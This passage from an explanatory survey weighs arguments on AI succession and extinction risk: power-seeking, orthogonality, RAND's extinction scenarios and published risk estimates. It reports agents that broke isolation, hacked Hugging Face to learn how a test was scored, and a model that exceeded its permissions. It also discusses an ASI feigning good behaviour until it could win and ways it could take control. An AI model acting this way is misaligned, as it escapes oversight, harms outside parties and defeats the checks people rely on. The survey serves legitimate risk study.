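| Position | Everyone freely stops having children, and conscious, happy AIs take over | The same, but the AIs are not conscious | AIs kill everyone, then live happily |
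|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | not bad | not bad | terrible, because of the killing |
| Further-loss, if happiness is what matters | possibly better than human survival | an enormous loss | terrible for the victims, but later happiness might outweigh it |
| Further-loss, if human relationships and culture matter | a serious loss | a serious loss | terrible, and a serious loss |
| Pro-extinctionist, because existence is a harm | humans are better off out of existence, but the AIs are harmed | good | terrible while it happens, and the AIs are harmed too |

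Successionists have more in common with Parfit and Sidgwick than with Benatar. They think the future matters enormously and that AI would make better use of it, whereas someone who, like Benatar, considers existence a harm would not want to create trillions of new minds. Environmentalists who want humans gone would also be unhappy to see data centres replace the forests. The top right cell of the table's further-loss rows is the most troubling for successionists, because a theory that only adds up happiness could approve of mass murder.

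### Do other transhumanists want the same thing?

*The Media Is Failing Us* (Torres, 2026) argues that attention to successionism hides a larger group who also expect *Homo sapiens* to disappear. Successionists would let AIs built from scratch displace people "like an invasive species let loose on an island". Many transhumanists reject this but, according to Torres, still want posthumans to take over if they are transformed versions of us. On this account, the two camps disagree only about who should replace the species. Torres claims inside knowledge as an active member of this movement from 2009 to 2019.

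Torres's evidence includes Sam Altman's hope of merging with machines and an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei writes that rapid medical progress might make it possible to "radically modify human biology", and that uploading might one day help humanity transcend its physical limits, though it carries risks. Torres also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for warning that superintelligence would kill everyone, asking whether humans are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around.

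The statements by Altman and Amodei show an interest in becoming posthuman, but they don't show that either man wants ordinary humans to die out. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say so publicly, and that someone could consistently want posthumans to exist without wanting them to replace us. Torres's argument that posthumans would lead to extinction relies on the prediction that they would have no use for ordinary humans. Even if that prediction is right, people who fail to foresee a result are not in favour of it. Yudkowsky's remark is closer to what Torres alleges, but it is a question quoted by an opponent.

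Transhumanists can also reply that enhancement should be voluntary. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom says people should choose for themselves which enhancements to use, if any. In Torres's own description of the plan to build an aligned ASI, the ASI would transform only those who want it to. This is a good answer to the charge that transhumanists want to get rid of people, but a right to refuse may offer little protection in practice. If enhanced applicants got every well-paid job, parents who disliked the technology might still feel they had to use it on their children, who would have no say.

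In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Vilaça (2026) objects that a 2025 article by Torres groups very different movements together and assumes that what is true of some is true of all. The group is called TESCREAL, an acronym for seven ideologies that include transhumanism and effective altruism. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* also questions whether the label is informative. Vilaça further objects that the article relies on two texts by Bostrom to represent transhumanists. This complaint has less force against Torres's later writing, which quotes several other people.

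Vilaça also has a personal grievance. Torres had linked a paper by Vilaça and Andrea Lavazza to "digital eugenics", a term Torres uses elsewhere for the wish to do away with biology. But the paper argues that if extinction were already imminent and irreversible, creating artificial successors would be better than doing nothing. Vilaça is right that this isn't successionism. Even *why i am not a successionist* accepts that a worthy AI successor would be worth building if human extinction were nearly certain.

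### How many successionists are there?

Evidence about how many people support successionism is mostly anecdotal. David A. Price's Wall Street Journal essay calls it a "niche position" in the AI world, though one with influential believers, whom he calls "cheerful apocalyptics". Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* explains that Price had previously divided AI leaders into optimists about alignment and people who wanted to halt development. Shapiro describes successionism's supporters as a small but growing group. Samuel, by contrast, says the view is not fringe and is becoming highly influential. She reports that Faggella's symposium was attended by staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and by people from think tanks that shape US government policy.

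Attending doesn't imply agreement. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, said he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella told him he was probably in the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him, which suggests that even the organiser thinks successionists are rare.

Estimates get much larger if they include people who expect AI to rule over living humans. Teslo (2026), who had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks, writes in *Handing over humanity* that many people she met there see control by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. An employee of a large AI company told her it was not his preferred outcome but was much better than everyone dying. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay of its author's personal views, describes a common but mostly unspoken assumption that human primacy will end. *why i am not a successionist* goes further and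 claims that a large fraction of AI safety researchers would accept replacement by a sufficiently advanced and aligned AI, but this is one person's impression.

Other industry leaders reject even a loss of control. In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns*, Meta's AI chief Alexandr Wang says people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Torres writes that approximately all the world's 8.3 billion people oppose a takeover by digital posthumans. That figure is rhetorical, but successionists are surely a very small minority of the public. They could still have a large effect if some of them ran an AI company. Stopping all human births would take the cooperation of billions of people, but a few people might be enough to release an ASI that nobody could control.

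## Would a superintelligence have reason to kill us?

An ASI could cause human extinction even if nobody wanted that outcome. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that any ASI built with present methods would cause human extinction. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *The Problem* makes much the same case. The ASI they describe kills people because they are in its way, or as a side effect of something else it is doing, rather than out of hatred.

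### The argument of Yudkowsky and Soares

Their argument has roughly five premises:

1. Engineers grow modern AI systems rather than designing them.
2. Training does not reliably give a system the goals its makers intend.
3. Whatever an ASI wants, it will nearly always do better with more resources and with nobody able to shut it down.
4. Human survival will not be among the things it wants.
5. If an ASI and humanity want incompatible things, the ASI will win.

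The conclusion is that an ASI would kill everyone. For that to be 95% likely, each premise would need a probability of about 99%, assuming the ones before it are true. (Whether an ASI could in fact win is a separate question from whether it would want to fight.)

The word "grow" refers to how companies make neural networks, the systems behind chatbots. A network contains billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure changes them little by little until the system performs well. Engineers write the procedure, but nobody chooses the numbers or understands in detail how they produce the system's behaviour, so if a chatbot threatens a journalist, engineers have no faulty line of code to correct.

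The behaviour that earns reward in training may not be what the makers intended. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) describes a system meant to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the top of the red brick, so it stood the brick on end instead. Another system learned to open chests with keys but also came to value the keys themselves. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

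MIRI compares training to evolution, which selected our ancestors only for passing on their genes. Humans ended up wanting other things, such as sweet and fatty food. These wants once helped our ancestors pass on their genes but now lead people to eat junk food. MIRI thinks it is hard to choose a safe goal for an ASI (outer alignment) and even harder to make an ASI adopt any chosen goal (inner alignment).

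An ASI might also have no goals, and so no motive to do anything. MIRI thinks this is unlikely because long projects keep running into obstacles, and only a system that persists and changes its plans will finish them. The chess program Stockfish has no feelings about winning, yet it keeps playing to win whatever its opponent does. Companies want AI that pursues objectives with similar persistence because it is useful.

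MIRI gives three reasons why an ASI with the wrong goals would be deadly. Humans need sunlight, food and air, and the ASI could use the same matter and energy for its own purposes. Humans could also build a second ASI with different goals, which would be a serious rival. If the ASI expanded its factories very quickly, their heat and waste could make the Earth uninhabitable within months, even if it didn't see us as a threat.

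### Could something so intelligent want something so stupid?

The premise that an ASI won't want humans to survive draws on the *orthogonality thesis*, which Bostrom named in 2012. It holds that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. The usual example is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make paperclips. If the thesis is true, an ASI would not become kind just by becoming more intelligent.

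Müller and Cannon (2021) object in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the case for extinction uses "intelligence" in two senses. A superintelligence outdoes humans in virtually all domains, and this general intelligence should include thinking about ethics and which goals are worth having. But Müller and Cannon find orthogonality believable only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goals one already has. Someone brought up to care only about paperclips could reflect on this and change her mind, so a generally intelligent machine should be able to do the same. A machine with only instrumental intelligence might be like a Go program, which plays superbly but never considers anything beyond the board.

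Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a paperclip maximiser could reflect on its goal but would need some standard to judge it by, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. If it considers protecting ecosystems instead, it will work out that switching would mean fewer paperclips, and refuse. It might switch under pressure. In one of his examples, a more powerful AI promises to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser changes its goal, and to destroy every paperclip it can find if it doesn't.

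Häggström is right that understanding ethics is different from caring about it. A con artist may know exactly how his victims will suffer and still not care. But Häggström also says that a machine that gave up paperclips for something worthier would never have been a pure paperclip maximiser. This is true by definition, so it isn't evidence about whether real AI systems will have a single fixed goal. People have many conflicting goals and revise some in the light of others, and a system trained on an enormous amount of human writing might do the same. Häggström concedes that the question is less settled if there are objective moral truths, since an ASI might discover them, but the ASI would still have to care about them.

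Orthogonality is also only a claim about which goals are possible, so it gives us little reason to expect any particular goal. The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes writers for defending this modest claim and then arguing as if hostile goals were likely. To show that an ASI would probably not care about humans, Yudkowsky and Soares need their claims about training.

### Do most goals lead to taking power?

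*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate goals. Bostrom lists preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. A machine whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi can't do so if someone switches it off, and it could calculate faster with more computers.

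Thorstad separates three easily confused claims: that power would help many agents achieve their goals, that many agents will therefore pursue power, and that they will pursue it so far that they permanently disempower humanity. The argument for extinction depends on the third, which is much stronger than the other two. He accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

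Some researchers have tried to prove that AI will seek power. In the best-known attempt, from 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues define the power of an agent in situation s as

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and V* is the most reward the agent could collect from now on, including R(s). γ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for more patient agents. E is the average over all the reward schemes the agent might have. Power is therefore the agent's average ability to collect future reward across those schemes.

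Turner and colleagues prove that situations with more options tend to give an agent more power, and that keeping options open tends to be the best choice. Suppose a patient agent can either shut down for good or stay on and settle into whichever of nine other states it likes best. If we shuffle ten different rewards among the ten states, shutdown gets the highest reward in only 10% of the arrangements, and the agent does better by staying on in the other 90%. They conjecture that such agents would also gather resources at the expense of others.

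Thorstad objects that "power" in this sense need not threaten anyone, since an agent that wants to save the whales has more of it if it can save more whales. He also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland had 91 states and there were nine others, the same counting would suggest that 91% of agents would choose to go there. But a sophisticated agent would presumably see that Dreamland is much like being switched off, in which case the number of states is little guide to what the agent will do.

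His most important objection is that no one gets their values from randomly shuffled rewards. A man who meets an old lady at a crossing could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. Only a quarter of the ways to rank these four options put helping first, and the proportion shrinks with every crime we add to the list. Lengthening the list doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random.

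In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumes random goals for the sake of argument. He finds that a rational agent with random desires is more likely to choose actions with more predictable results, to keep its desires, and to make choices that lead to more choices later. He finds no general tendency to seek survival, resources or technology. An agent that prefers having more choices might play Russian roulette if surviving a round gave it another choice and the safe alternative ended the game. Gallow adds that an agent can be more likely to do something without being likely to do it. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but most will say neither.

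Gallow also proves that an agent with random desires and n options will choose any given option with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which makes his other results less reassuring. If the agent had three options and one was to exterminate humanity, the chance of extermination would be at least 25%. With ten options, the minimum would fall to about 0.2%, though the true figure could be much higher. Random goals would therefore be extremely dangerous even without instrumental convergence, and the best reason for hope is that training does not produce them.

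Philosophers also disagree about whether an ASI would protect its goals from change. Gallow thinks goal preservation is the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require it, because once an agent drops a goal, it isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. Defenders of Bostrom can reply that the agent still has the old goal when it decides whether to drop it. A parent who loves her children would refuse a pill that made her stop caring about them, even though she wouldn't miss them after taking it.

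Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, argues that instrumental convergence contains some truth but often predicts little, because we can't always tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. The thesis predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An ASI might well be such an agent, so comparisons with ordinary people and bank robberies may be misleading.

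Whether an AI has reason to attempt a takeover depends on both its chance of success and its concern for humans. Suppose it gets 100 units of what it wants by leaving humans in charge. A successful takeover would get it more than 100 units, and a failed one would get it nothing. The AI also counts the harm a successful takeover would do to humans as a loss. The table shows how likely success would have to be for the attempt to be worthwhile.

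| Loss it assigns to harming humans | Prize of 1,000 units | Prize of 1,000,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 10% | above 0.01% |
| 500 | above 20% | above 0.01% |
| 800 | above 50% | above 0.01% |
| 950 | never | above 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | never | never |

A moderate concern for humans is enough to prevent a takeover with the smaller prize but makes almost no difference with the larger one. Thorstad calls this kind of misalignment "rapid swamping" and says nobody has given good reason to expect it. Whether an ASI would have reason to take over depends largely on whether its goals could use unlimited resources. In Gallow's example, an AI whose only goal was to deliver a quart of milk would gain nothing from conquering the world, and doing so would delay the delivery.

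These philosophers show that nobody has proved an ASI would seek to disempower us, but not that building one would be safe. Gallow calls for more empirical work on what future AI systems are likely to want.

### What AI agents did in 2026

Some evidence comes from AI agents that broke their makers' rules. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data online. METR's August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main motive was to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

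This is instrumental convergence on a small scale. The agents broke into another company's systems to learn how the scorer worked, which would help them get a good score. They seem to have pursued the score itself rather than the skill their makers meant it to measure. But they were taking a hacking test, so breaking into computers was close to what they had been told to do. METR did not report that they were trying to hurt anyone or gain lasting power. It also had to infer their motives from their actions and written reasoning, which may not reveal what drove them.

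In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In the company's internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. An agent may exceed its permissions because it misjudges them, because it is too eager to finish the task, or because it has some goal of its own. Only the last would come close to what Yudkowsky and Soares describe, and a failed test doesn't show which of these happened.

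Anthropic publishes ratings of the risk that its models will cause a catastrophe by acting on misaligned goals. Its early 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 rated the risk of sabotage as very low but not negligible. This is mild evidence against the view that training always produces dangerous goals. However, the company was judging its own product, and the model could not take over the world, so the low rating is only weak evidence about more capable models that could.

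The incidents support the premise that training does not reliably give a system the goals its makers intend. They are much weaker evidence that an ASI would want to get rid of people, because the agents overstepped limits to finish tasks humans had set. More capable systems might make fewer such mistakes, since they would better understand what people want, but they might also find more ways around limits that kept them from a goal.

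MIRI argues that no test on today's systems can settle whether a superintelligence would have reason to kill us. Watching a candidate play a board game would reveal little about whether to give him great power, because he would know that he was being watched and that nothing was at stake. Similarly, an ASI with bad goals could behave well until it was strong enough to win. MIRI has a point, but this makes its theory hard to test. If bad behaviour counts as a warning and good behaviour might be a disguise, very little that a company could observe would count against the theory.

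### Reasons to think it would leave us alone

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that humans have this drive because their ancestors competed for mates and status. AI did not evolve this way, so it would lack the drive unless someone built it in. This is a good reply to anyone who imagines a machine that enjoys power, but Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't assume that AI would enjoy power. The chess program Stockfish takes its opponent's pieces because doing so helps it win, without any urge to dominate.

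The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a related objection in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He argues that the paperclip story assumes an AI could be smart enough to take over the world yet fail to understand what people meant when they asked for paperclips. It also assumes that the engineers who could build such a machine would be foolish enough to give it control without testing it.

The behaviour of chatbots supports Pinker's point about understanding. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the AI researcher Stuart Russell imagines an AI that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to test treatments. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, it refused, and its answer was that its aim would be to save lives without causing needless harm. Thorstad thinks systems trained on nearly all of human knowledge are much less likely to misread a goal than the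 simple programs that collected keys or tipped over bricks.

MIRI replies that an AI can give the right answers in an ethics test without having human values. It worries that an ASI would understand what people want and not care. Similarly, people who use contraception understand that evolution selected sex for reproduction, but they don't want as many descendants as possible. Still, it is probably easier to train a system to share human values if it understands them. MIRI's evolution analogy also leaves out a difference that favours humans. No one could notice and correct the drift in our ancestors' desires, whereas companies can test a model, retrain it, or decide not to release it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. These checks have limits, since the damage in the Hugging Face attack happened during a test.

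Others think an ASI might want power, but not enough to kill everyone for it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs to countries, which seek power but don't usually wipe out all their rivals, partly because they may care at least a little about the people who live in them. Even slight concern might be enough for an ASI to spare us, since it would lose very little of the Sun's light by leaving us the Earth. An ASI with no concern for us would have no reason to give up even that little.

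An ASI might also find humans useful to trade with. MIRI answers that trade protects the weaker side only while the stronger side gains more from trading than from taking what it wants by force. This is correct, but trying to kill everyone might provoke a nuclear war or destroy factories and power stations that the ASI still needed. These risks would protect people only until the ASI could run everything without them.

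Fear of a rival ASI is a stronger motive for killing us than the need for resources, because humans might build a rival no matter where the first ASI lived. But an ASI strong enough to kill eight billion people could probably also take away their advanced chips and watch for attempts to make more, and would then have little to fear from them. Unless it cared about people for their own sake, its choice might depend on which method took less effort and was more certain to work.

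The disagreement about training depends partly on how suddenly ASI arrives. MIRI thinks engineers must get an ASI's goals right on the first attempt that matters, because a mistake could kill everyone before they could correct it. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *The problem* objects that MIRI's case relies on a very fast transition, and asks what would change if people had three years to work with AIs of nearly human ability before any were clearly superintelligent. Researchers could study systems that were capable of serious deception but not yet of taking over, and use them to help check their successors. MIRI considers it unsound to rely on AIs that might be misaligned, since they could hide problems instead of reporting them. Three years would give researchers a better chance of finding out whether AIs do this, but discovering that they do would help only if companies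 then delayed building the next system.

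## Could a superintelligence kill every human, and how likely is it?

Even an ASI with a reason to kill people might be unable to kill all of them. The world has 8.3 billion people, spread over every continent, and a few thousand survivors might be enough to continue the species. The probability of extinction therefore depends on both how likely an ASI is to attempt it and how likely the attempt is to succeed.

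### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In May 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues tried to disprove the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try to, and they did not count a collapse of civilisation that left survivors.

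The team first considered nuclear war. They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. There are too few to hit everyone or contaminate all the farmland, and the resulting nuclear winter would probably leave some people alive. This finding applies to existing weapons, and RAND's Dr. Geist told The Debrief that a country could probably build an arsenal big enough to threaten extinction "if it really wanted to". According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), RAND thinks an AI could not cause a nuclear launch "at present" but might be able to if governments gave AI a part in launch decisions.

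The team couldn't reach a verdict on the second scenario, engineered disease. Vermeer thinks a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it infected. But people would cut themselves off once they realised what was happening, and an AI would have to find and kill these isolated groups by some other means.

In the third scenario, an AI changes the climate on purpose. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. But industry can make greenhouse gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide, and enough of them would leave nowhere habitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND report's conclusion that this is "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The RAND team added that it was unclear how AI would help bring this about, and whoever tried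 would have to hide a very large industrial operation.

Vermeer's summary that AI would find it "very hard" to get rid of us therefore makes RAND's hypothesis sound better supported than it was. The hypothesis held in one scenario, may have failed in another, and remained undecided in the third.

The team also concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed: the goal of causing extinction, control over important physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people so that they helped it and didn't notice what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without humans to maintain it. The last requirement may be the hardest for any AI that resembles today's. Data centres depend on power stations, spare parts and repair crews, so an AI that killed most people in 2026 would soon lose its electricity, while many people were still alive.

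Robots could remove this obstacle. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, MIRI's Nate Soares says that robots able to build power plants and more robots would be "a new mechanical life form", and that humans might not notice when they could no longer switch it off. According to the same article, Elon Musk, who wants to build such robots, has repeatedly missed his own deadlines for selling even the first ones. Vermeer accepts that someone might create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

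### The last few thousand people

Killing 99% of humanity would leave 83 million people, about as many as live in Germany. A disease that killed 99.99% would leave 830,000. To leave fewer than 5,000, a catastrophe would have to kill more than 99.99994%.

The survivors would also be the hardest people to reach. They might be on remote islands, at polar research stations or in communities that had closed their borders early. This would make it harder to kill everyone who remained with a second method. If two disasters each killed 99.9% of people at random, only about 8,300 people would survive both. But if remoteness protected the same people both times, as many as 8.3 million could survive.

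Survivors might still die out later. In its report, RAND warns that a small population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, and that a capable attacker would probably combine several methods. Where the survivors lived would also matter. Five thousand people might rebuild if they all lived in one valley, but if they were split into a hundred groups of 50 that never met, each group might be too small to last.

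### Means that nobody can list

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objects that RAND gives no reason why an advanced AI would use only three methods. It compares RAND's approach to trying to predict the plans of something much smarter than oneself. The review *Extinction of the human species* also predicts that new technology will make more destructive weapons possible, so a study of present dangers may miss more serious future ones.

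A beginner playing chess against the best program can be sure of losing without knowing what moves it will make. Likewise, people might be able to predict that an ASI would defeat them without knowing how. But the beginner's confidence comes from thousands of earlier games, and nobody has a record of contests with an ASI. The rules of chess also limit what skill can achieve, since even a perfect player can't win with only a king. A reader of the Observatory's article argues similarly that a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, and that RAND's critics could at least have named one that RAND left out.

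The Observatory's better argument is that an AI could take control without killing everyone. When German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam in 1940, about 1,150 people died, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. The same share of the world's population would be about a million people. Once in control, an AI could cause extinction by any method and at any pace, and the survivors would have no army or government to protect them.

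The Dutch surrendered to an invading army already deep inside their country, so Rotterdam doesn't show that threats alone would be enough. But the occupation that followed supports the claim about control. The Nazis murdered about three quarters of the country's Jews within five years, which they could not have done without governing it. RAND's arithmetic therefore applies best to an AI that attacks a world that can still fight back. If an AI already ruled, how many humans there were and how widely they were spread would only affect how long extinction took.

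Taking control would be difficult too. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith considers how an AI might do it. It could copy itself, would be immune to disease, and would have no home territory to retaliate against. But the world's infrastructure is suited to human bodies, new technology takes time to build, and an AI more capable than any individual might still lose to large organisations with trustworthy AI of their own. Current systems can't cause humanity to lose control, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Axios cites in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

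Vermeer writes that none of RAND's scenarios could happen by accident. Soares and Yudkowsky, however, think a superintelligence could also kill everyone as a side effect of its growth.

The earlier figures on waste heat show roughly how much growth this would take. Suppose a machine economy started with as much power as humanity uses now, about 20 terawatts, and got its energy from nuclear fuel. Its power use would have to double between 12 and 13 times before it released as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, which would warm the planet by about 50 °C. Much less warming would make most of the world unliveable. With one doubling a year, people would have a decade to notice and respond. MIRI's suggestion that it could happen within months requires a doubling every few weeks, which no industry has come close to. Extinction as a side effect would therefore require either extraordinarily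 fast growth or humans who had already lost the power to respond.

### Can anyone test these claims?

The argument became front-page news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He warned that AI developers sincerely think their work might wipe out humanity by the end of 2030. Evan Hubinger, a researcher still at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade.

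Several critics objected that such claims cannot be proven wrong. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable, or they become like religious arguments. In the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), Vermeer called forecasts of extinction "prophecies" that depend on "critical untestable assumptions". Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, said that appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence are "handwaving" and that laws need measurable evidence. He added that making a working pathogen takes many delicate steps and that existing laws restrict the supplies. Coxon himself admitted that he found it "very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

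Soares thinks the details don't matter, because a self-improving AI would find methods that people can't imagine. Information Age's *How would AI actually kill all humans?* calls this an annoying catch-22, in which only a superintelligence could know what a superintelligence would do. The critics are right that this makes the claim very hard to argue with, because whenever someone explains why a particular plan would fail, Soares can answer that the ASI would use a better one.

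Hubinger's forecast has a different problem, which is that humanity's survival would be only very weak evidence against it. If he had said that AI would certainly kill everyone by September 2036, survival past that date would prove him wrong. But he gave extinction a 10% chance, which leaves a 90% chance of survival. Someone who now gives Hubinger's 10% and a sceptic's 0.1% a 50% chance each of being right should still give Hubinger's a 47% chance if humanity survives the ten years.

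Sceptical claims are no easier to test, because no experiment can show that an ASI would fail to kill everyone. That is not a reason to expect safety. People can, however, test whether AI is gaining the capabilities on RAND's list. If robots in 2035 still can't keep a power station running without human help, sudden extinction that year is very unlikely. If they can, and AI systems also run factories and laboratories with little supervision, one of the strongest reasons to doubt that an ASI could kill everyone will no longer hold.

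Another complaint, from the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, quoted by Reporter.gr, is that these scenarios often treat humans as passive observers waiting to lose control. Carlsmith gives reasons to expect people to respond. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, and most countries have held back from human cloning. He expects AI to cause smaller disasters first, which might prompt governments to act. These warnings would help less if AI improved so quickly that the first serious disaster left no chance to respond.

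Some critics also question the motives behind the warnings. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who advises OpenAI on risk, says that doomsday stories help AI companies recruit. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argues that a constant focus on such "fantasies" has made AI's present harms worse. Neither claim, even if true, would show whether an ASI would be deadly.

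### Six steps to catastrophe

One way to estimate the risk is to divide it into steps. Carlsmith gives a probability for each of six steps happening by 2070, assuming that the previous ones have happened. He considers AI systems that can make plans, understand how power would help them, and outperform the best humans at some work that brings power, such as science or hacking. These systems need not be superintelligent.

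| Step | Probability | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power against their makers' wishes are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
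| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith published his estimate of about 5% in 2021, and in May 2022 he added a note that it had risen to more than 10%. Raising each of the first five probabilities by about a seventh, so that 65% became 74% and 40% became 46%, would be enough to bring the total to 10%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for each step, he got totals from about 1% to 40%.

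Critics of this method, including Yudkowsky, think it makes disasters look too unlikely. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so each extra step lowers the total. Someone who never gives any step more than 90% can't give a six-step argument more than 53%, or a 12-step version of the same argument more than 28%. People may also judge a step without fully imagining that the earlier ones have happened. In a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, many other things have probably gone wrong, so the next step should seem more likely than it does today. A catastrophe could also happen without all six steps, so Carlsmith treats his total as a minimum and would add a percentage point or two.

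He acknowledges these problems but replies that some events do require many things to go wrong, and that an argument with fewer steps may only hide those requirements. He adds that his figure might be too high, because detailed visions of the future are usually wrong and because most of the people he discusses the subject with were already worried about it.

Carlsmith's result is the chance of existential catastrophe, which includes outcomes where people permanently lose power but survive. Estimating the chance of extinction also requires the chance that humans would die out after losing power. If that were 50%, his original numbers would give a 2.7% chance of extinction. RAND's study is mostly about this step from losing power to extinction.

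### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how humanity might survive. They start from the argument that AI will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. In each of their "survival stories", one of these premises is false. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming that powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If neither happens, the AI's goals might lead it to leave humanity alone, or people might reliably detect and disable any AI with the goal of destroying humanity.

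Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. If each has a 50% chance of coming true when the ones before it have failed, the chance that all four fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. If each has only a 20% chance, this rises to 41%, and at 10% it is 66%.

This method reverses one of the biases in Carlsmith's. Someone who is reluctant to call anything very likely will give low probabilities to whatever she has to judge, so disaster will look unlikely if she judges the steps towards it and likely if she judges the survival stories. Estimating the risk both ways is a useful check, because answers as far apart as 3% and 40% mean she doesn't yet have a settled view.

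The estimate also depends on which stories are included. RAND's work suggests a fifth, in which a hostile AI escapes control but can't reach everyone. If that story also had a 50% chance, the risk would fall from 6% to 3%. However, if "extremely powerful" already means powerful enough to destroy humanity, the fifth story is only a version of the first.

### What the estimates say

The table collects estimates from surveys, a forecasting tournament and some well-known individuals. The estimates cover different outcomes, which the last column lists.

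| Who | When | Question | Answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in a tournament | published 2023 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | extinction |
| AI experts in the same tournament | published 2023 | the same | 3% | extinction |
| The tournament's superforecasters | published 2023 | AI kills at least 10% of people by 2100 | 2.1% | mass death |
| Nine expert forecasters | 2023 | an AI catastrophe kills most of humanity by 2200 | 30.5% | mass death |
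| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | 2022 and 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | 5% (median) | extinction or disempowerment |
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | 2022 and 2023 | the same, because humans can't control AI | 10% (median) | extinction or disempowerment |
| Toby Ord | 2020 | unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | existential catastrophe |
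| Carlsmith | 2022 | power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070 | over 10% | existential catastrophe |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 2025 | everyone dies if anyone builds an ASI with present methods | yes, with no percentage | extinction |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | over 10% | extinction |
| Dario Amodei | quoted in September 2026 | a catastrophic outcome | 10–25% | not defined |
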